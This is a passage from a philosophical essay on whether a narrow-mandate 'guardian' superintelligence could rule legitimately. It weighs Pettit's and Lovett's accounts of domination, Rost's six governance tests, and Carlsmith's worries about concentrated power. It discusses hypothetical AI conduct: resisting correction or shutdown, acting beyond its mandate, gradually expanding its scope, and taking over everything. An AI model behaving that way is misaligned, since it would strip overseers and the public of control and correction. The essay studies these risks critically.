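3. A power that decides little needs little justification.
4. So a minimal guardian is easier to justify than a general ruler.

People seem to reason this way about ordinary jobs. A town may hire a lifeguard after a short interview but hold an election for mayor, largely because a lifeguard decides much less.

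### Whether exit rights and harm floors take sides

The first premise is hard to dispute, but a guardian can cope with disagreement better than most rulers. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopes for the world after human-level AI, observes that people agree more easily about what counts as a disaster than about what counts as flourishing. For example, Catholics, Marxists and libertarians want very different societies, but nearly all of them want to avoid a plague.

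Exit rights are more divisive. Suppose a village believes that anyone who abandons its faith will suffer in hell forever. If a guardian flies out a daughter who wants to leave, her parents will think it is helping her toward that fate. The guardian can do this without claiming that they are wrong about hell, but it acts as if their belief gives them no right to keep her. If the belief is true, the guardian has helped to cause the worst harm there is.

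A defender can reply that a rule with unequal effects may still be neutral in its reasons. If births and deaths cancel out in a village of 1,000 people and 2% of the villagers leave each year, about 364 will remain after fifty years, while a village that people enjoy living in may lose nobody. But the guardian doesn't aim at this result. It lets the daughter go because adults disagree about religion and nobody should settle the matter by force, and that reason doesn't depend on any religion being false.

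The parents reject this reason too, because they think the village has authority over its members' souls. The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. For Rawls, reasonable people are willing to live on fair terms with those who disagree with them, so parents who would lock up their daughter don't get a veto. This is sensible, since a principle that needed her captors' approval would never free her. But it means exit rights rest on a liberal view of the individual, which some communities sincerely reject. Similarly, a community that regards beating children as a religious duty would reject the values behind a harm floor.

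The survey acknowledges that the rule against imposing values on others is itself a higher-level value. It still favors locking in the rule as the "least-committal commitment" available, because the rule keeps the most options open and people could recover from its errors. Under a guardian, people could recover only if they could still amend its mandate.

The survey also raises the possibility that engineers might create digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives go. A right to exit would not help such minds. To protect them, a guardian would have to decide which kinds of mind people may create, and so would itself be settling one of the deepest questions of value.

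The second premise is therefore true of most things communities care about, such as worship and marriage, but false of their authority over members who want to leave. A village whose members want to stay loses very little, but one that has to hold them may lose everything that makes it distinctive.

### Power that nobody uses

The third premise does not distinguish between what a power decides and what it could decide. Suppose a man has a key to every house in town and has only used the keys to let in neighbours who had locked themselves out. He has little to explain about those visits, but the neighbours may still want to know why he has the keys.

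In *Just Freedom* (2014), the philosopher Philip Pettit discusses Nora, the heroine of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald dotes on her and lets her do almost anything she likes, but nineteenth-century law and custom would let him stop her whenever he chose. Pettit thinks Nora is unfree because everything she does depends on Torvald's goodwill, so he dominates her even when he does not interfere. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that for Pettit, a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them only if they have "equally shared control" over those in power.

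By this standard, an unbeatable guardian that people do not control dominates everyone, and narrowing its mandate does not change that. Torvald forbids Nora to eat macaroons. If he promised to forbid nothing else, she could do more, but she would be no better able to hold him to it.

Thomas Simpson objects in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that Pettit's standard would leave nobody free. If enough of your neighbours joined forces, they could do what they liked to you, and no constitution can remove that ability. A defender of the guardian might add that people already live under a power they cannot resist. But the neighbours would have to find one another and agree on a plan, and many would refuse. A guardian could act alone, so its power over each person is much more immediate.

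Frank Lovett's theory of domination supports a better defence of the guardian. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), he argues that people suffer domination when they depend on a relationship in which somebody else has arbitrary power over them. Power is arbitrary to the extent that it is not constrained from outside by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. A landlord who can evict a tenant because he dislikes her has arbitrary power. If a court enforces a lease that allows eviction only for unpaid rent, he dominates her much less, even if he is just as rich.

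People would depend on a guardian completely, because they could not leave its territory, and it would be far stronger than they are. On Lovett's account, it would therefore dominate them if its power were arbitrary, but not if known rules reliably bound it, however strong it was. This argument is the best philosophical support for the difference-in-kind reply.

The requirement that the limit come "from outside" is hard to meet, because nobody outside the guardian would be strong enough to restrain it. If the guardian cannot break its rules, the limit at least does not depend on its will, and one could reasonably call the design an outside constraint. If it merely never wants to break them, the limit is part of its character, like Torvald's fondness for Nora, although it might last much longer. The villagers would also have to know that the limit works, so a proof that the government kept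 secret would not be enough.

| Guardian | Pettit | Lovett |
|---|---|---|
| Has kind aims but no fixed rules | Dominates | Dominates |
| Could break its rules but never wants to | Dominates | Probably dominates, unless its aims count as an outside constraint |
| Provably cannot break its rules, which nobody can change | Dominates, because people have no control over it | Does not dominate where the rules are clear |
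| Provably cannot break its rules, which everyone has an equal say in changing | Might not dominate | Does not dominate where the rules are clear |

A guardian can pass Lovett's test while enforcing bad rules. One that reliably stopped every woman from leaving home would not be arbitrary in his sense. He could call it unjust for another reason, but that would mean a power can be illegitimate without dominating anyone. Pettit's test better explains what people lose under a bad mandate they cannot change.

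A guardian would also remove some domination, because a daughter who can leave depends less on her father. Lovett thinks a just society minimizes total domination, so he could accept a strictly bound guardian because it would free people from village tyrants. Pettit also wants the state to protect people from private masters, but he would insist that people control whatever protects them.

### Whether the AI or its builders would dominate

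If a guardian AI had no will of its own, it could not dominate anyone, but the people who built it might.

Who holds arbitrary power over everyone else depends on how much control the builders keep. If they can secretly give the guardian orders, they dominate everyone else through it. If a panel can change the guardian's mandate, the danger comes from whoever controls the panel. If the builders have given up all control but the guardian still has to choose between readings of "coercion", the guardian holds whatever arbitrary power remains.

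Even if the builders gave up control, they would already have chosen the rules that everyone's descendants had to live under. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* contains a good example of why that is troubling, although Neyman uses it to argue against early claims to space. In the example, England gives each of the other great powers a part of Canada in 1700 in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Neyman thinks we should now consider such a treaty illegitimate. The powers of 1700 did not speak for people alive today, and they had no idea how much they were giving away.

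A treaty that created a permanent guardian would have both faults. Its negotiators could not speak for people born in 2300, and they might badly misjudge what a much more intelligent machine would make possible. Neyman can reply that his watchman leaves the division of the galaxy for later, but the treaty would still give away later generations' ability to resist the guardian, which they might value more than the galaxy.

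A company can write rules for its AI that do not bind the company itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the *California Law Review* website, objects that the document does not constrain Anthropic and does not govern the version of Claude supplied to the US Department of Defense. In February 2026, the department demanded unrestricted access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused, and one of its conditions was that Claude not be used for fully autonomous weapons. Even people who approve of that decision had to rely on the company to make it.

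A guardian's founders would therefore have to live under the same mandate as everyone else and show that they had not kept a second version, with different rules, for themselves.

### Rost's six tests

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, thinks theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly the same kind of mind, so the ruled can follow a ruler's reasons, judge his results and tell when he has overstepped. He calls this cognitive comparability, and thinks it would not hold if the ruler were a superintelligence.

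Rost considers a case quite close to a guardian. In it, a superintelligent AI has authority over a limited domain, such as monitoring treaties, and governments keep everything else. Humans can suspend or dissolve the AI, and its authority lapses unless they periodically renew it. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to fulfil its mandate. He then applies six tests and considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any one of them.

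| Test | What it asks | Problem Rost finds | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Could citizens accept the reasons for its power? | They may be unable to follow its reasoning | New political theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone demand explanations and impose penalties? | Overseers may be unable to judge its explanations | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | It may be able to resist them | Technical progress, though Rost calls this contested |
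| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | It is too capable for them to control | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | It can do almost everything better, so its scope grows | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Could the world manage if it failed? | Too much depends on one system | Better institutions |

Rost thinks the failures of accountability and corrigibility are mainly due to the limits of current technology. The other four come from the gap in ability itself, so they would remain no matter how engineers built the system.

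The AI's scope could grow innocently. Legislatures that saw it do well might give it more work, each time by a proper vote. In a pandemic, it might act beyond its mandate and win approval afterwards because it had succeeded. And since problems overlap, it could always find some connection between its task and somebody else's. Rost thinks institutions could resist each of these pressures with a constitution that is hard to change, emergency rules written in advance, and independent judges of where the AI's domain ends.

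He warns that a check has to be effective as well as formal. The European Commission must review a proposed law if enough national parliaments object that the EU should not act on the matter, but it can legally go ahead after the review. In 2012, twelve parliaments used this procedure against a proposal on collective action by workers. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments.

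The remedy for dependence on a single system is to have several AIs that check one another. This has the limits discussed in the previous section, but Rost is right that people at least know how to think about dividing power.

Rost thinks people do not know how to think about reasons that nobody can follow. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, as long as the judges received warnings about its limitations. The program's owner kept its workings secret, claiming them as a trade secret. Rost calls this opacity, and disclosure or better tools could fix it. A superintelligence might instead be incomprehensible, meaning that people could inspect every step of its reasoning and still not understand it. Its power would then fail Rawls's requirement, because citizens cannot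 endorse reasons that they cannot assess.

Non-domination fails in a similar way. When an ordinary institution dominates people, reformers can restrict its mandate or replace its officials. But if the AI dominates because it is far more capable than everyone else, those reforms don't remove the cause. Rost says Pettit never had to ask what it would mean to contest such a being's decisions.

These failures also tend to occur together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but a legislature can still question its governor and refuse to reappoint him. The checks on a superintelligence all rely on the same human ability to judge what it is doing. Suppose three independent checks each miss 20% of abuses. All three will miss the same abuse only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if they all rely on one group of experts, and those experts are fooled 20% of the time, all three may fail together 20%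 of the time.

### Where Rost's conclusions can be resisted

Incomprehensible reasoning looks like a smaller problem for a minimal guardian than Rost suggests. He argues that a superintelligence limited to thoughts people can follow would lose its advantage. But a guardian could use that advantage mainly to find things out. People may not understand how it worked out that a farmer was keeping a slave in his cellar, but they can look in the cellar and understand why the guardian freed the slave. Detectives and sniffer dogs already find evidence by methods that a jury could not reproduce.

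This answer fails when the guardian acts on a prediction. If it destroys a laboratory because the research would have led to a plague in eleven years, people cannot check its reasoning the way they could open a cellar and find captives. They would have to trust it, and the scientists would have a serious complaint. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by its results. A guardian could accept that limit when dealing with captives, but hardly when dealing with engineered viruses.

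Rost considers the objection that an AI was bound to fail his framework because he drew it from democratic theories that require citizens to understand and control their rulers. He replies that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions, with central banks, for example, doing fairly well on accountability. This shows that it can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could pass. The result for non-domination follows almost directly from his description of the case. If domination means a capacity that people do not control, then an AI defined as too capable for them to control must dominate them. A critic of the guardian would say that this lack of control is the problem with it.

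His rule that one failure is enough also seems too strict. He accepts that existing institutions do not satisfy all six tests perfectly, and that the European Union still leaves some domination in place. If people tolerate partial failures there, they need a way to judge how bad a failure is.

The claim that non-domination requires new theory is also doubtful. Rost says a more permissive framework might rely on constraints strong enough to prevent arbitrary interference however capable the AI is. Lovett's account already comes close to this. The gap is mostly in engineering, because nobody knows how to build constraints that effective.

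In another respect, Rost is more generous than critics of the guardian would be, because his AI can be dissolved and needs periodic renewal. Some proposed guardians would resist any change outside a very difficult procedure. Such a guardian would do worse on his tests, even if a fixed mandate prevented the gradual growth in scope that worries him.

### Three standards for judging a guardian

Suppose the guardian's mandate is narrow but its power is undiminished. A strict critic would say that it must still meet the full standard of legitimacy for a ruler of the world. Armies follow something like this rule with nuclear weapons. An officer who promised to launch missiles at only one small target would still have to pass the full background check before getting the launch codes.

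The strict view is right about a guardian whose limits nobody can verify, since people would be exposed to everything it could do. It is less convincing if the guardian cannot exceed its mandate. Such a guardian would still need careful control, but people would have little to fear from it in matters outside that mandate.

A more moderate view gives a discount in proportion to how little the guardian decides and how little choice it has when it decides. A simple calculation shows how much this discount depends on reliability. Let the burden of living under a narrow guardian be 1, and the burden of living under an AI that rules everything be 1,000. If p is the chance that the guardian leaves its mandate and takes over everything, the expected burden is

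(1 − p) × 1 + p × 1,000.

| Chance of leaving the mandate (p) | Expected burden | Discount compared with total rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.9 | About 10 times |
| 1% | 10.99 | About 90 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.01 | About 990 times |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern would hold for any large gap between narrow and total rule. A short mandate is very valuable if the guardian almost certainly keeps to it, and much less valuable otherwise. Pettit would object that Nora's position is still unacceptable even if Torvald is unlikely to change his mind. Even someone who accepts the calculation would need evidence for p, and the tests available today could not show that p is as low as one in 100,000.

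The moderate view seems the best of the three for judging what a guardian does. A machine that only frees captives needs less justification than one that also writes the school curriculum. But the guardian's supremacy needs a separate justification, and a limited mandate can make it easier to justify only if outsiders can verify that the limits hold.

#### Judging the guardian against the alternatives

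The remaining view is that a guardian's legitimacy depends on the alternatives. A perfectly free world is not one of them, so the guardian should be compared with war, a race between rival AIs, or a machine that rules everything. On this view, failing to consult people need not make a guardian illegitimate, just as someone in a burning building would not normally refuse a ladder because the firefighters had not consulted him.

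Forethought argues this way when it says its design may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe. It compares the design with an AI that decides everything important and with a "hedonium shockwave", in which machines would convert everything they reached into matter that experiences pleasure and does nothing else. The watchman leaves far more room for human choice than either. But showing that a design is the minimum requires comparing it with milder options, not only more drastic ones.

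Forethought argues against having no watchmen, but there are several options between that and its own design. People could delay sending out probes while they settle the rules, which Forethought thinks may be wise. Neyman suggests that if AI improves gradually, the great powers on Earth could sign a more conventional treaty, building stronger systems in stages and inspecting each other's training. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* expresses the hope that technologies favouring defence over attack could let power stay distributed, though its author would reconsider if those technologies did not arrive in time. Any of these options might fail, but they would be easier to abandon than an unbeatable machine.

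The philosopher William MacAskill suggests another basis for comparison in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. Travellers lost in the wilderness can see that reaching higher ground would help, even if they don't know where they should end up. MacAskill thinks a society can similarly seek things that are useful for almost any goal, such as material abundance, an ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It should also keep many futures open and help people reflect on their values.

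The essay's list helps show what a good guardian would have to do, though the essay does not discuss guardians. A guardian that prevented war would give people time to think, and one that protected exit would let them try different ways of living. A guardian would fail as a waystation if people could never move on from it. MacAskill also wants a viatopia's institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. An unbeatable guardian could provide that stability while closing off the futures it was supposed to keep open.

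*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a paradox in waystations generally. Making catastrophe very unlikely may require huge, irreversible decisions about world government and settling space, but those are the decisions people wanted time to think about. Building a permanent guardian would be one such decision.

#### What the comparison tends to leave out

In *When "yang" goes wrong* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes about the danger of solving such problems by concentrating power. He discusses Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, published a few weeks after Alexander's archipelago essay. Alexander feared that ruthless competition would destroy everything people value, and concluded that the only way out was to install a "Gardener" over the entire universe. He admitted that putting one mind in charge of coordination risks creating a tyrant like Stalin. The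 Gardener would promote human values generally, so it is much more ambitious than a guardian, but Carlsmith's worry applies to both. He mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of using AI to destroy the world's advanced computer chips before anyone can build a lethal system, and asks what else someone with that much power could do.

Carlsmith thinks people can easily miss this danger if they picture the world as a contest between agents with different goals, because power then seems safe as long as the right goals win. But people have learned from Stalin and other tyrants to value checks and balances, open societies and individual rights, whoever is in charge. Judging a guardian only by whether its aims are better than its rivals' ignores these lessons. Carlsmith does not say which risks of tyranny are worth taking.

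Carlsmith is less hostile to control than this may suggest. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), he imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If ordinary rivals are wasting resources in a race, they can agree to slow down, because they would all rather keep the resources for something else. Locusts enjoy the race, so others have nothing to offer them. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, despite the risks. If he is right, treaties and trade may not be enough, and the case for some kind of guardian is stronger.

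But he also warns that people tend to support control because they imagine their favourite version of it, when they may get a totalitarian version or one that stagnates like an old monopoly. So the fair comparison is between the guardians that governments would probably build and the treaties they would probably sign. Almost any guardian would look good if we imagined it as flawless and assumed that everyone would break the treaty.

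Anthropic's constitution for Claude, of which Carlsmith is a lead author, treats concentrated power as a danger in its own right. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the constitution requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. According to the technology blogger Belshaw, it also tells Claude to resist helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful demonstrators.

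This leaves open whether a guardian would be acceptable, because the constitution objects to *illegitimate* concentrations of power, and defenders claim that theirs would be legitimate. The comparison with a soldier is more telling. One soldier's refusal helps because a commander needs many soldiers, and a crowd may survive if enough of them refuse to fire. A guardian would act alone. It might refuse a criminal order from its builders, but if it misjudged which orders were criminal, there would be nobody else to refuse them.

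There is another reason why a guardian that compares well with the alternatives may not be legitimate. The philosopher A. John Simmons distinguishes showing that a state is better than having none, which justifies it, from showing that it has a right to rule particular people. An excellent gardening company might improve every garden in a street, but this doesn't entitle it to dig up the lawn of someone who never hired it. Emergencies weaken this objection without removing it. A firefighter may enter a house without permission but has to leave once the fire is out.

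The comparison would also differ from person to person. Someone in a city that expects a nuclear attack has much to gain from a guardian, while someone on a peaceful island may gain little and still lose the power to resist. If a few governments made the comparison for everybody, they would probably give their own fears the most weight. The daughter in Alexander's story might then get protection from war but no way out of her village.

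Even a fair comparison between a guardian and its alternative would go out of date. If a guardian is legitimate because the alternative is a war between AI powers, people will need to ask again in fifty years whether that war is still likely. The guardian's success could make it less likely, by giving countries time to build trust and better defences. If nobody can retire the guardian, it will keep ruling out resistance after the emergency that justified it has ended.
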